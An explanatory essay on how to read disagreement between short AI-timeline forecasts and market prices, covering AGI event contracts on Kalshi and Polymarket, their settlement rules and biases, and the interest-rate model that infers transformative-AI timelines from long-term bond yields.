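# Whether a Short AI Timeline Is a Bet Against the Market: Interpreting Disagreement Between Forecasters and Prices

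## The question, the forecasts and the basic concepts

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some defined level of ability or influence. Fully stated, it is a probability distribution over dates, and it counts as short when most of the probability falls within about ten years. Economists care most about transformative AI, which would have an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Those who study it through interest rates define it more narrowly, as AI that causes either economic growth of 30% a year or human extinction.

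Investors also make forecasts. Anyone who lends to the US government for thirty years has to guess what those years will bring, and the interest rate depends on the guesses of everyone who trades the loan. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people who expect to be far richer soon, or to die soon, have little reason to save, and that less saving would push long-term rates up. They inferred from the low rates at the end of 2022 that investors gave little weight to transformative AI. Rates are only somewhat higher now. On 31 March 2026 the thirty-year real interest rate (the rate after inflation) was 2.75%, according to Halperin in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). That was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms.

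Suppose someone expects transformative AI by 2030. Are they claiming that the market has mispriced US government bonds, of which private investors hold trillions of dollars? If so, they could profit by trading on that belief, and it is fair to ask why they aren't. If not, they need to explain how their belief is compatible with the price. The answer depends on what exactly they expect to happen and on how much anyone can infer from a price about what traders believe.

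### What the forecasters are forecasting

Some of the shortest timelines in print at the end of 2026 come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a milestone they call the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best humans working without AI. All six authors think it will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

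Less than three months before these forecasts, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029. The largest single cause of the change since then was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's own model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been under 4%. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, so much of the new forecast depends on one uncertain number. However, the group's simple extrapolations from other data also give dates in 2027 or the first half of 2028.

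Other forecasters give similar dates for different things. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028, according to a November 2026 report on the news site Digg. He defines this as an agent that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis's definition requires human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test", which a system would pass by deriving general relativity after being trained only on what people knew in 1911. Most people could not do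 this, so a system might meet Legg's definition years before it passed Hassabis's test.

Other forecasts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, together with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. News reports usually shorten its main result to "AGI by 2050", which leaves out three conditions.

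- The definition is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.
- The date is the year in which more than half the panel will *agree* that such a system exists, which could lag its arrival.
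- The median of 2050 is conditional on that agreement coming before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80%.

Given that condition, the experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier, while the superforecasters' median year is 2047. Multiplying by the 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the unconditional median is in the 2050s or early 2060s. This is rough, since medians across people do not multiply exactly. The panel answered half a year before METR's report. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that almost everyone, superforecasters most of all, expected slower progress than occurred over the 18 months to October 2026.

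A second question in the same survey comes closer to transformative AI. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, or about 35% to an impact at least as large as agriculture's. They gave only about 20% to agreed AGI by 2039. Some of the difference may come from comparing an average with a median. Some of it presumably comes from the AGI definition, because a system could transform the economy and still fail the definition by costing too much or being unable to do one occupation.

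"2027" and "2050" can therefore be answers to different questions. The Superhuman AI Researcher concerns staffing inside one company, which could reach that milestone in a year when national output grew by 2%. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, affordable and widely recognised. Transformative AI in the interest-rate literature requires either the whole economy to grow about ten times as fast as it does now or humanity to go extinct. A person could expect automated researchers in 2027, agreed AGI in 2032 and 30% growth in 2045 without contradiction. Whether such gaps are plausible is disputed, since many people with short timelines expect the steps to follow each other quickly. But only a forecast about growth or extinction can be compared directly with bond prices.

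### Prices and the efficient market hypothesis

A security's price is the amount a buyer and a seller last agreed on. If some traders think a bond is too cheap, they buy it, which raises the price until they no longer think so. The efficient market hypothesis generalises this idea. In Chow and colleagues' loose version, a security's current price incorporates all public information about it, so nobody should expect to make money systematically by trading on that information. The price can still be wrong under this hypothesis. Chow and colleagues say that it almost certainly is, but that no one knows whether it is too high or too low.

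Two of their examples suggest that traders can infer facts before they are public. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, stock traders seem to have identified the responsible firm before any definitive information was released. In 1954, after hydrogen bomb tests were announced, the share price of lithium producers rose 461% while the share prices of firms producing radioactive metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred from this that the bomb contained lithium. Forecasting the world economy's growth rate in the 2040s differs from both cases, in which the answer already existed, some people knew it, and it bore on particular companies. Chow and colleagues offer more relevant evidence in the correlation between real interest rates and later growth, and they list tests of how well markets forecast over long horizons as future work.

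In 1970, the economist Eugene Fama explained why it is also hard in principle to show that a market is inefficient. An investigator has to compare the actual price with the correct one, which comes from a model of how investors value assets. If the two differ, the market may be wrong or the model may be. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem. It applies here because nobody observes the date at which bond traders expect transformative AI. Economists use a model to infer that date from a yield, and another model would give a different date from the same yield.

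### From a price to a probability

Even a contract written directly on the event does not give the traders' probability. Take an event contract, which pays one dollar if some stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that investors believe. Let *m1* be the value to them of one more dollar if the event happens, and *m0* its value if the event does not. The contract is then worth *p·m1* to them. A safe bond that pays a dollar in either case is worth *p·m1* + (1 − *p*)·*m0*. Dividing the first by the second gives the contract's price as a fraction of the safe bond's:

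*q* = *p·m1* / (*p·m1* + (1 − *p*)·*m0*)

This *q* is the risk-neutral probability, the one an observer would infer from the price by assuming that investors value a dollar equally in every outcome. If *m1* and *m0* are equal, *q* equals *p*. Otherwise the price overweights the outcome in which people value money more.

Fire insurance is a familiar example. Suppose a house has a 0.2% chance of burning down this year, so $1,000 of cover pays out $2 on average. Suppose also that a dollar is worth three times as much to the owner after losing the house. Then *q* is about 0.6%, and the owner would pay about $6 for the first $1,000 of cover. (Each further $1,000 is worth a little less, because the earlier cover already offsets part of the loss.) Treating the $6 as a forecast would overstate the chance of fire by a factor of three.

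Real premiums exceed the expected loss partly because insurers have costs and want a profit. Competition keeps the rest of the markup down, since an insurer can cover thousands of houses that rarely burn together. Nobody can spread the risk of an event that changes everyone's fortunes at once, as transformative AI would. The table shows how far the price could then differ from investors' estimate of the probability when they all give the event a 50% chance.

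| What the event does to investors | *m1* relative to *m0* | *q* when *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Makes them poorer, so that a dollar is worth three times as much | 3 | 75% |
| Leaves them as they were | 1 | 50% |
| Makes them four times as rich | ¼ | 20% |
| Kills them | 0 | 0% |

The row for fourfold riches is based on the baseline assumption of Chow and colleagues that the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to consumption. Five years of 30% growth would multiply an economy by about 3.7, so the case is plausible to anyone who takes explosive growth seriously. Traders who gave such a boom even odds would price the contract at around 20 cents on the dollar. To recover the 50% probability from that price, an observer needs an estimate of *m1*/*m0*, and no comparable event is on record from which to make one. Chow and colleagues also point out that asset prices behave roughly like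 an average weighted by wealth, so the relevant investors are mostly the wealthy ones.

The same weighting helps an observer infer investors' expectations from bonds. Money matters least in a world of abundance, so investors who expect abundance will hold bonds only at a low price, which means a high interest rate.

### Three readings of the gap

A forecaster whose probability for an event is far above the one a price implies can say that the traders' probability, *p* in the formula, is low and correct, that it is low and mistaken, or that the price does not reveal *p* for that event.

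Halperin holds that the traders are right, or at least that they deserve considerable deference. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said that markets are not pricing in transformative AI in the next five or ten years, "maybe even the next 20", and that markets are pretty good at predicting the future. Halperin still thinks a late-1990s style AI boom is quite plausible in the near term and a rapid acceleration is possible in the long run. Chow and colleagues answer "Probably!" when asked whether low rates should change anyone's mind, but they describe their argument as one model among several that a person should weigh.

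Someone who accepts the model of Chow and colleagues and keeps a short timeline has to conclude that bond traders are making an enormous mistake. Chow and colleagues put the sum at stake in US government bonds alone at $1 trillion or more. They report that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote publicly that he was short thirty-year government bonds, a position that gains when long-term rates rise. A trader in that position has to explain why others have not already corrected the price. The usual explanation is limits to arbitrage, the costs and risks that stop informed people from correcting a wrong price by trading. Many people in San Francisco do back short timelines with money, and Halperin speaks of tens of billions of dollars and of people committing their own careers, but they are mostly using the money to build AI companies, not to bet against bonds.

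Someone can also hold a short timeline and consistently think markets are efficient if the price is not evidence about that timeline. Defenders of the interest-rate argument accept several such cases. Halperin concedes that growth of 5% a year, though astounding by modern standards, would be hard to detect from interest rates. Chow and colleagues regard share prices as a poor guide to timelines. They also allow that if a hostile AI killed everyone overnight, the market might never correct, so informed traders could not profit from moving the price beforehand. They think few people can justifiably rely on this last case, because it requires believing both that the takeover would be very sudden and that traders do not compete hard to act before one another. Even someone who expects such a takeover would benefit from borrowing at today's rates and spending the money now.

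The most common case probably comes from the difference between milestones. Someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 but explosive growth only in 2045 can accept the yield on a ten-year bond but not the yield on a thirty-year bond, which matures a decade after the boom begins.

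## What the prices of AGI contracts measure

Event contracts on AGI are closer to a direct market forecast than bonds are. Each contract has a deadline, and people commonly read a price of 44 cents as a 44% chance that the event will happen by then. The best-known exchanges are Kalshi, which is regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and Polymarket, where customers trade with cryptocurrency.

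Kalshi has one contract on whether any company will announce AGI and another on whether OpenAI will. The prices below are from around the middle of 2026 and come from *When will any company achieve AGI?* and *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, two listings by Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts. Where the table gives a range for OpenAI, other aggregator sites showed a different figure.

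| Deadline | Any company announces AGI | OpenAI announces AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | | 5–15% |
| Before 2028 | | 26–29% |
| Before 2029 | 64% | |
| Before 2030 | 71% | 44–45% |
| Before 2031 | 73% | |

Taken at face value, a 71% chance of AGI before 2030 is a very short timeline. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave about a 20% chance that AGI would be agreed to exist by 2039. Most of the difference probably comes from the contract's settlement rules.

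### What a contract pays on

Under its one-sentence rule, the OpenAI contract pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI. The rule doesn't define AGI, and OpenAI is the only source used to determine the outcome. Polymarket's version, as reproduced by the tracking site Struct, also accepts an announcement by an official representative of OpenAI and allows a consensus of credible reporting as evidence.

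Kalshi's any-company rule is longer, but the extra text is about wording, and the rule doesn't require anyone to test the company's system. The announcement must explicitly state that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. A private company's announcement qualifies only if at least two of the listed news organisations cover it.

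Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has used the word "AGI" loosely. On a podcast in March, he declared that AGI had been achieved, defining it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Kalshi's contract was still trading months later, so the exchange evidently did not treat the podcast as an official announcement. In September, Huang declared that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI. That statement, made by one company about another, fits neither of Kalshi's rules.

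A remark between those two is harder to classify. On Nvidia's August earnings call, Jensen Huang said that the company had "achieved AGI" and almost immediately called the milestone "senseless", according to AInauten's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia achieved AGI, again*. Taken literally, the remark satisfies the any-company rule if an earnings call counts as an official announcement. Kalshi decides such questions, so interpreting the contract's price after August requires knowing how it ruled.

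By stricter definitions, Huang was wrong each time. Roytburg describes a ten-point list, by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, for testing whether a system can do things a well-educated adult can, such as master a new video game within hours. Halperin told Roytburg that by this sort of standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", however astounding the models are.

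The capability could also arrive with no announcement of AGI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", and a press release that used only his term would not trigger a payout. A company might keep quiet to avoid regulators, or avoid the term "AGI" because it had come to sound dated. Companies can also have financial reasons to announce AGI. Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft published in October 2025, OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts verified that OpenAI had reached AGI.

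The effect of all this on a forecast is easy to calculate. Let *c* be the chance that the capability exists by the deadline, *a* the chance of a qualifying announcement if it does, and *b* the chance of one if it doesn't. The contract then pays with probability *c·a* + (1 − *c*)·*b*. Suppose that the price of 71% for "before 2030" is exactly this probability, and that *a* is 90%. The implied chance of the capability depends on *b*:

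| Chance of an announcement without the capability (*b*) | Implied chance of the capability by the deadline (*c*) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 73% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 37% |
| 70% | 5% |

The same price is compatible with both near-certainty that AGI won't exist by 2030 and a strong expectation that it will. A trader needs a view on *b* to buy the contract, but others can't infer that view from the price. Huang's remarks suggest that *b* is fairly high for "any company", since there are many companies and one careless executive is enough. It is presumably lower for OpenAI alone, so the OpenAI price is a somewhat better, but still poor, guide to capability.

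Traders also risk an exchange settling a contract in a way they did not foresee. *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026) describes a dispute over whether Cardi B had performed in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, which millions of people had watched. Kalshi found the outcome ambiguous and settled at the last traded price, Polymarket paid the holders of Yes on a similar contract, and at least one Kalshi trader complained to the CFTC. An announcement of AGI is at least as open to dispute.

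### How much money is behind the price

Few people trade these contracts. By June 2026, according to Struct, the Polymarket contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2027 had 504 traders and $78,000 in trading volume, or about $155 per trader. Volume counts a contract every time it changes hands, so it is a poor measure of how much money traders have committed at any one time. Struct put the contract's liquidity, roughly the value of orders waiting for someone to accept them, at about $9,100, so a single buyer with that much money could have moved the price a long way.

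Other AI contracts attract far more money. A Polymarket contract on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company on 30 June had drawn $3.15 million. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported that bets on the release of an OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. Interest in AGI contracts may have fallen, since the expired 2025 version had 1,000 traders and $358,000 of volume, though it accumulated these over a full year. Yes shares in the 2025 contract last traded at a tenth of a cent.

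Thin trading produces inconsistent prices. On 28 March 2026, PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) listed Kalshi's any-company contract at 51% for an announcement before April 2028 and 48% for one before July 2028. Any announcement that meets the April deadline also meets the July one, so the July price should be at least as high.

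An error of a few points like this one can persist even when everyone can see it, because trading on it may not be profitable. Buying Yes for July at 48 cents and No for April at 49 cents costs 97 cents, and at least one of the two must pay a dollar, so the trader is guaranteed a profit of at least 3 cents before fees. But Kalshi's standard fee, under the schedule in force in 2025, was 7% of *price* × (1 − *price*), or about 1.75 cents on each of these contracts. The two fees total 3.5 cents, which is more than the guaranteed profit. The trader would also have to wait up to two years, and the listed prices may have been available for only a few contracts.

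The differences in price between deadlines are even less reliable than the prices themselves. In March, the any-company price rose by one point between the 2029 and 2030 deadlines and by five points between 2030 and 2031. By mid-2026, those increases were seven points and two points. Traders are unlikely to have learned something that made an announcement much more likely in 2029 and less likely in 2030.

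Kalshi also limits how much one person can hold. In a November 2024 filing with the CFTC, Kalshi defines the limits as a number of contracts per member for each strike (here, each deadline) and adds accountability rules for large positions. Limits like these make manipulation harder, but they also restrict how far a well-informed trader can correct a wrong price.

### The cost of waiting

A trader who buys a contract with a distant deadline gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere. Suppose a trader sees a 60% chance of an announcement within three years and could earn 4.8% a year on a safe investment. If the exchange pays no interest, a Yes contract is worth $0.60/1.048³ to them, or about 52 cents.

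Waiting for the payout lowers the value of No as well as Yes, so the price doesn't necessarily understate the probability, and scaling it up isn't a reliable way to recover the probability. The same person values No at 0.40/1.048³, or about 35 cents. The exchange creates Yes and No in pairs that cost a dollar together, so No costs 35 cents only when Yes costs 65. This trader will buy Yes below 52 cents, buy No when Yes is above 65, and stay out at any price in between. The price could be anywhere in that 13-cent range, and people who believe 60% would not trade to correct it.

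Interest narrows the range of prices at which a trader stays out. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, including collateral, to customers who keep a minimum balance, although it can change the rate at any time. At that rate, the trader in the example stays out only between about 58 and 62 cents. CryptoNewz's *Polymarket Lures Bettors With Highest 4% Yield Amid Kalshi’s Weekly Volume Surge* describes a variable 4% reward on Polymarket for holding positions in selected political and geopolitical markets. It lists elections, the balance of power in Congress and foreign leaders as examples, but not AGI. People who would otherwise put their money in shares rather than a savings account need a higher return, so they will stay out over a wider range on either exchange.

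Early settlement can push the price of Yes up slightly. Kalshi's terms for a contract on AI model release dates, for example, bring the expiry forward if the event happens. If an AGI contract works the same way, a buyer of Yes who is right may get the dollar years before the deadline, while a buyer of No always has to wait for it. The previous section's adjustment for how much a dollar is worth in each outcome also applies. It is small if little else changes when AGI is announced, and large if the announcement comes with an economic boom.

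### What traders believe

Even with no fees, no waiting and no doubt about the rules, a price does not reveal what traders believe on average. The economist Charles Manski showed this in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006), using a model in which traders have different beliefs, equal budgets and no aversion to risk. Each trader therefore spends their whole budget on Yes if they think its probability is above the price, and on No if they think it is below.

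If the price of Yes is *π*, one dollar buys 1/*π* contracts of Yes or 1/(1 − *π*) of No. The numbers of Yes and No contracts have to match, which happens only when the share of traders on the Yes side equals *π*. So a price of 44 cents means that 44% of traders put the probability above 44% and the other 56% put it below, but it doesn't show how far above or below.

The average belief could be anywhere from 19% to 69%. If the bulls all put the probability just above 44% and the bears all put it at zero, the average is 0.44 × 0.44, or 19%. If the bulls are all certain and the bears are all just under 44%, the average is 69%. In general, at a price of *π*, the average lies between *π*² and 2*π* − *π*². For the any-company contract at 71 cents, the bounds are 50% and 92%.

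Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that Manski's bounds are wide because the traders in his model stake everything they have on a small difference of opinion, which few people do. They assumed that the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to a trader's wealth, as Chow and colleagues later assumed for consumption. A trader with wealth *y* and belief *p* then buys *y*(*p* − *π*)/(*π*(1 − *π*)) contracts, where a negative number means buying No. These purchases add up to zero only when *π* equals the average belief weighted by wealth, which is the simple average if rich and poor traders hold similar beliefs. Under other plausible attitudes to risk, they found that the price was usually within a few points of the average, though the gap was larger when beliefs were widely spread or the price was close to zero or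 one.

The reply is convincing for most contracts, but less so for AGI, because beliefs about AGI vary so widely. Position limits also affect what the price measures. If every trader held the maximum number of contracts, each side would need the same number of traders, and the price would be the median belief. It is reasonable to read a 44-cent price as somewhere near the centre of traders' beliefs, but it may differ from their average by more than a few points.

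### Long shots and long horizons

Economists have long found that bettors overpay for long shots. Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers found in *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (2010) that people who backed American racehorses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of their stakes, compared with 5.5% for those who always backed the favourite. They favoured the explanation that bettors overestimate small probabilities over the explanation that they enjoy risk.

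The same pattern appears on Kalshi. In *Makers and Takers* (2025), Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan examined more than 300,000 of its contracts. Prices became more accurate as contracts neared their close, but people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. Those who bought at above 50 cents made a small profit. If the contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 had the same bias, a price of 5 cents would correspond to a chance of about 2%.

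The problem gets worse the longer traders must wait to be paid. Suppose a trader correctly gives an event three years away a 5% chance, and the exchange pays no interest. By the same arithmetic as before, this trader won't buy No until the price of Yes is above about 17 cents, so optimists can hold the price at three times the true probability without giving anyone a reason to bet against them. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen set out a model of this kind in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013) and tested it on 1,787 markets with more than 500,000 transactions. Prices were reasonably accurate close to expiry, but further out they were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. Only a trader unusually willing to wait could profit from the error.

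Nam Anh Le's more recent *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) has a much larger sample of 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le found that in every subject area, accuracy depended on the time left on a contract, and that it also differed between subjects. Political prices were persistently too close to 50% on both exchanges.

These samples contain few contracts that resemble those on AGI. Kalshi opened in 2021, so a study published in 2025 could not include a contract's price five years before its deadline, and most of the exchange's contracts settle in far less time. The studies support a modest correction. The long-shot bias is small for prices between about 40% and 75%, and if Page and Clemen's result applies to AGI contracts, the true chance of an announcement is slightly further from 50% than the price. The low prices for near deadlines are probably too high.

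A single upset is weak evidence about whether market prices are accurate. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* that Francesca Hong lost a Democratic primary in August 2026 after Kalshi and Polymarket both gave her overwhelming odds. But if prices are accurate, about one in twenty events priced at 95% should fail to happen, and only a large collection of such events can show whether they fail more often than that.

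### Forecasting platforms

Nobody on Metaculus or Manifold stands to win money from a correct forecast about AGI, although news reports often group both platforms with Kalshi. Manifold users trade contracts much as they would on an exchange, but with a play currency called mana. Metaculus has no trading. Each forecaster submits a probability or a distribution over dates, and the site combines the submissions. Its scoring rule gives the most points, on average, to people who report what they believe.

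Metaculus avoids several of the problems above. Forecasters don't have to tie up capital, rich forecasters count for no more than poor ones, and the value of a dollar after an AI boom doesn't matter. Its questions can also be about capabilities. The best-known question on general AI requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and reach set scores on tests of knowledge and programming. These criteria differ from most people's idea of AGI, particularly in requiring robotics, but a chief executive's claim to have built AGI wouldn't satisfy them.

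These advantages come with a weaker incentive to be accurate. A forecaster who is careless about 2035 loses only some points in 2035, and a person who believes the price is badly wrong cannot profit by correcting it. This may not matter much for short-term questions. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber et al., 2004) compared a play-money exchange with a real-money one on 208 American football games and found them about equally accurate. But unlike questions about AGI, football games settle within days and give forecasters constant practice.

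The platforms differ in their questions as well as their incentives. Drew reported that Manifold's users gave about even odds to AGI arriving before 2036, while traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in the following year at 11–15%. Because these questions cover different events and periods, the figures don't conflict and can't be averaged into one forecast.

### How large the disagreement is

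Forecasters have to convert a forecast of AGI into the probability of an announcement before comparing it with one of these prices. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance to AGI, by their own definition, before 2030, and think a company would announce AGI 90% of the time if it existed and 50% of the time if it didn't. Their probability for the any-company contract would then be 82%, against a price of 71%. If they lowered the 50% to 20%, their probability would be 76%, only five points above the price.

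Even the larger gap is a weak reason to trade. Including a fee of about 1.4 cents, the contract costs 72.4 cents, and by the forecaster's estimate it is worth 82 cents on average, a gain of 13%. From mid-2026 to the deadline, that is about 3.6% a year, or 7% with Kalshi's interest, and the forecaster sees an 18% chance of losing the whole stake. An early announcement would improve the annual return. But many people expect about as much from a diversified share fund, so not buying the contract is hardly evidence that a forecaster with a short timeline is insincere.

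A sceptic who gives AGI a 10% chance before 2030 can also accept the price of 71% if they think executives will use the word anyway. Forecasters disagree with the price only if a gap remains after they convert their AGI forecast into a forecast of how the contract will resolve, and if that gap is larger than the few points that fees, waiting and thin trading can explain. On Polymarket, they would be disagreeing with about 500 people, who had traded some $155 each, over what OpenAI will announce.

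## How long-term interest rates are turned into a forecast of AI

A US Treasury bond pays the same amount whether or not a chief executive announces AGI, so it avoids the settlement problems of AGI contracts. A $9,000 purchase also has no noticeable effect on its price. But AI affects a bond's price only by changing people's willingness to lend, so inferring an AI timeline from bond yields requires a theory of lending. Chow and colleagues applied the standard theory to AI in a January 2023 blog post, which they expanded that November into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

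### Why growth and extinction both raise rates

Suppose a household can either spend one more dollar now or lend it for a year at a real interest rate *r*. If the repayment would be worth more to the household than the dollar is now, it should lend more. If the repayment would be worth less, it should lend less. It stops adjusting when the two are equal. If the value of a dollar is again inversely proportional to consumption, the condition is

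1/*c0* = (1 + *r*) / ((1 + *ρ*)·*c1*)

Here *c0* and *c1* are consumption this year and next, and *ρ* is the yearly rate at which the household discounts the future. If consumption grows at a rate *g*, the condition becomes 1 + *r* = (1 + *ρ*)(1 + *g*), which for small rates is very nearly *r* = *ρ* + *g*. The general version is the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

The parameter *σ* measures how fast the value of a dollar falls as people get richer. When it is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of a dollar to them, and when it is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value to a quarter. (The paper uses *σ* for the inverse of this parameter, so its version of the rule is *r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*.)

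A household that expects to be rich next year can borrow and spend some of the money now, but a whole economy can't, because next year's goods don't exist yet. If many people want to borrow and few want to lend, the interest rate rises until enough people are willing to wait.

With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. If everyone were certain that growth was about to jump to 30%, the rate would be 31%. Real rates never exceeded 5% in the data Chow and colleagues collected.

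The prospect of extinction raises *ρ*, which includes the chance of dying before a loan falls due. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. If this person borrows $10 at a real rate of zero, they expect to repay only $5. They will want to borrow until the rate reaches 100%, when the expected repayment is $10. A lender with the same beliefs would demand the same rate. A high yield could therefore mean either that investors expect a boom or that they expect to die.

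The argument concerns long-term rates. Over a year or two, higher rates often accompany slower growth instead, because a central bank slows the economy when it raises rates above their natural level.

### When the date is uncertain

Nobody is certain of 30% growth, and that uncertainty greatly reduces the effect on yields. A bond's price depends on how much a dollar will be worth to investors when the bond matures, averaged over the possible outcomes. Suppose investors see a 50% chance that growth of 30% a year will start tomorrow and last for thirty years. If that boom happens, people will end up more than two thousand times as rich, so an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing to them. The bond's price today is therefore about half what it would be if the boom were impossible. For a payment due in thirty years, halving the price adds only about 2.3 percentage points to the annual yield,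 compared with 28 points if the boom were certain.

In the model that Chow and colleagues used for their main results, the economy grows at 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives, which has some chance of happening each year. Once it arrives, there is an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% and a 15% chance that humanity dies out. Chow and colleagues took the 15% from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, and the yearly chances of arrival from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI by comparing trends in computing power with estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. A smoothed version of Cotra's 2022 forecast gives a 2% chance each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052.

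If transformative AI is impossible, the model gives a real interest rate of 2.8% at every horizon. On Cotra's timeline, the thirty-year rate is 5.9%, or 3.1 points higher. The table compares this rate with those for other timelines, and its middle column follows from each timeline's assumptions.

| Chance of transformative AI | Average yearly chance over thirty years | Rise in the thirty-year real rate |
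|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.2% | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.3% | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.7% | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 12.9% | 13.0 points |

The interest rate rises by almost the same amount as the yearly chance of arrival, because arrival in the model is close to a default. After ten years of 30% growth, people consume about fourteen times as much as before, and an extra dollar is worth about 7% as much to them. After extinction, a dollar is worth nothing. Lenders gain little from being repaid in either case, so they ask for extra interest to match the risk. This is also why AI alignment hardly affects the rate in the model. Moving the chance of extinction on arrival from 0% to 100% raises the thirty-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

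Pessimism about ordinary growth has a larger effect. When Chow and colleagues added a 20% chance, which they consider unrealistically high, that the economy stops growing for good by 2053, the predicted rise in interest rates under Cotra's timeline shrank from 3.1 percentage points to 2.1. People who fear stagnation have a reason to save, and their savings hold rates down.

### From a yield to a date

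The near match between the last two columns lets an observer run the calculation backwards. Let *y0* be the yield that investors would require if they thought transformative AI impossible, and let *h* be the hazard rate, the chance that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. Suppose a dollar is worthless after arrival. Investors will then pay only for the outcomes in which AI has not arrived by the time the bond matures in *T* years, and these have a probability of exp(−*hT*). Spread over *T* years, that discount adds *h* to the yield:

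*y* = *y0* + *h*

The median arrival date is ln 2/*h* years away, or about 0.69/*h*.

The yields come from Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS). As Lange (2026) explains in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, the principal of these bonds rises with the consumer price index, so a buyer who holds one to maturity knows in advance what the return after inflation will be. Economists who use ordinary bonds have to subtract an estimate of expected inflation, and the choice of estimate can affect the result as much as AI does. In September 2023, a simple statistical forecast based on past inflation would have given 3.7% for the following year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. TIPS yields are also imperfect, because they include compensation for the risk that rates will change and for the bonds being harder to sell than ordinary Treasuries.

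The thirty-year TIPS yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and, according to Halperin, 2.75% on 31 March 2026. If the whole 1.15-point rise came from AI, the hazard rate is 1.15% a year and the median arrival is about 60 years away. If the entire 2.75% came from AI, meaning investors would otherwise lend for thirty years at no real return, the median is about 25 years away. The St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* gives an average of 2.62% for March 2026, and that difference of 0.13 points would lengthen the first estimate from 60 years to 68.

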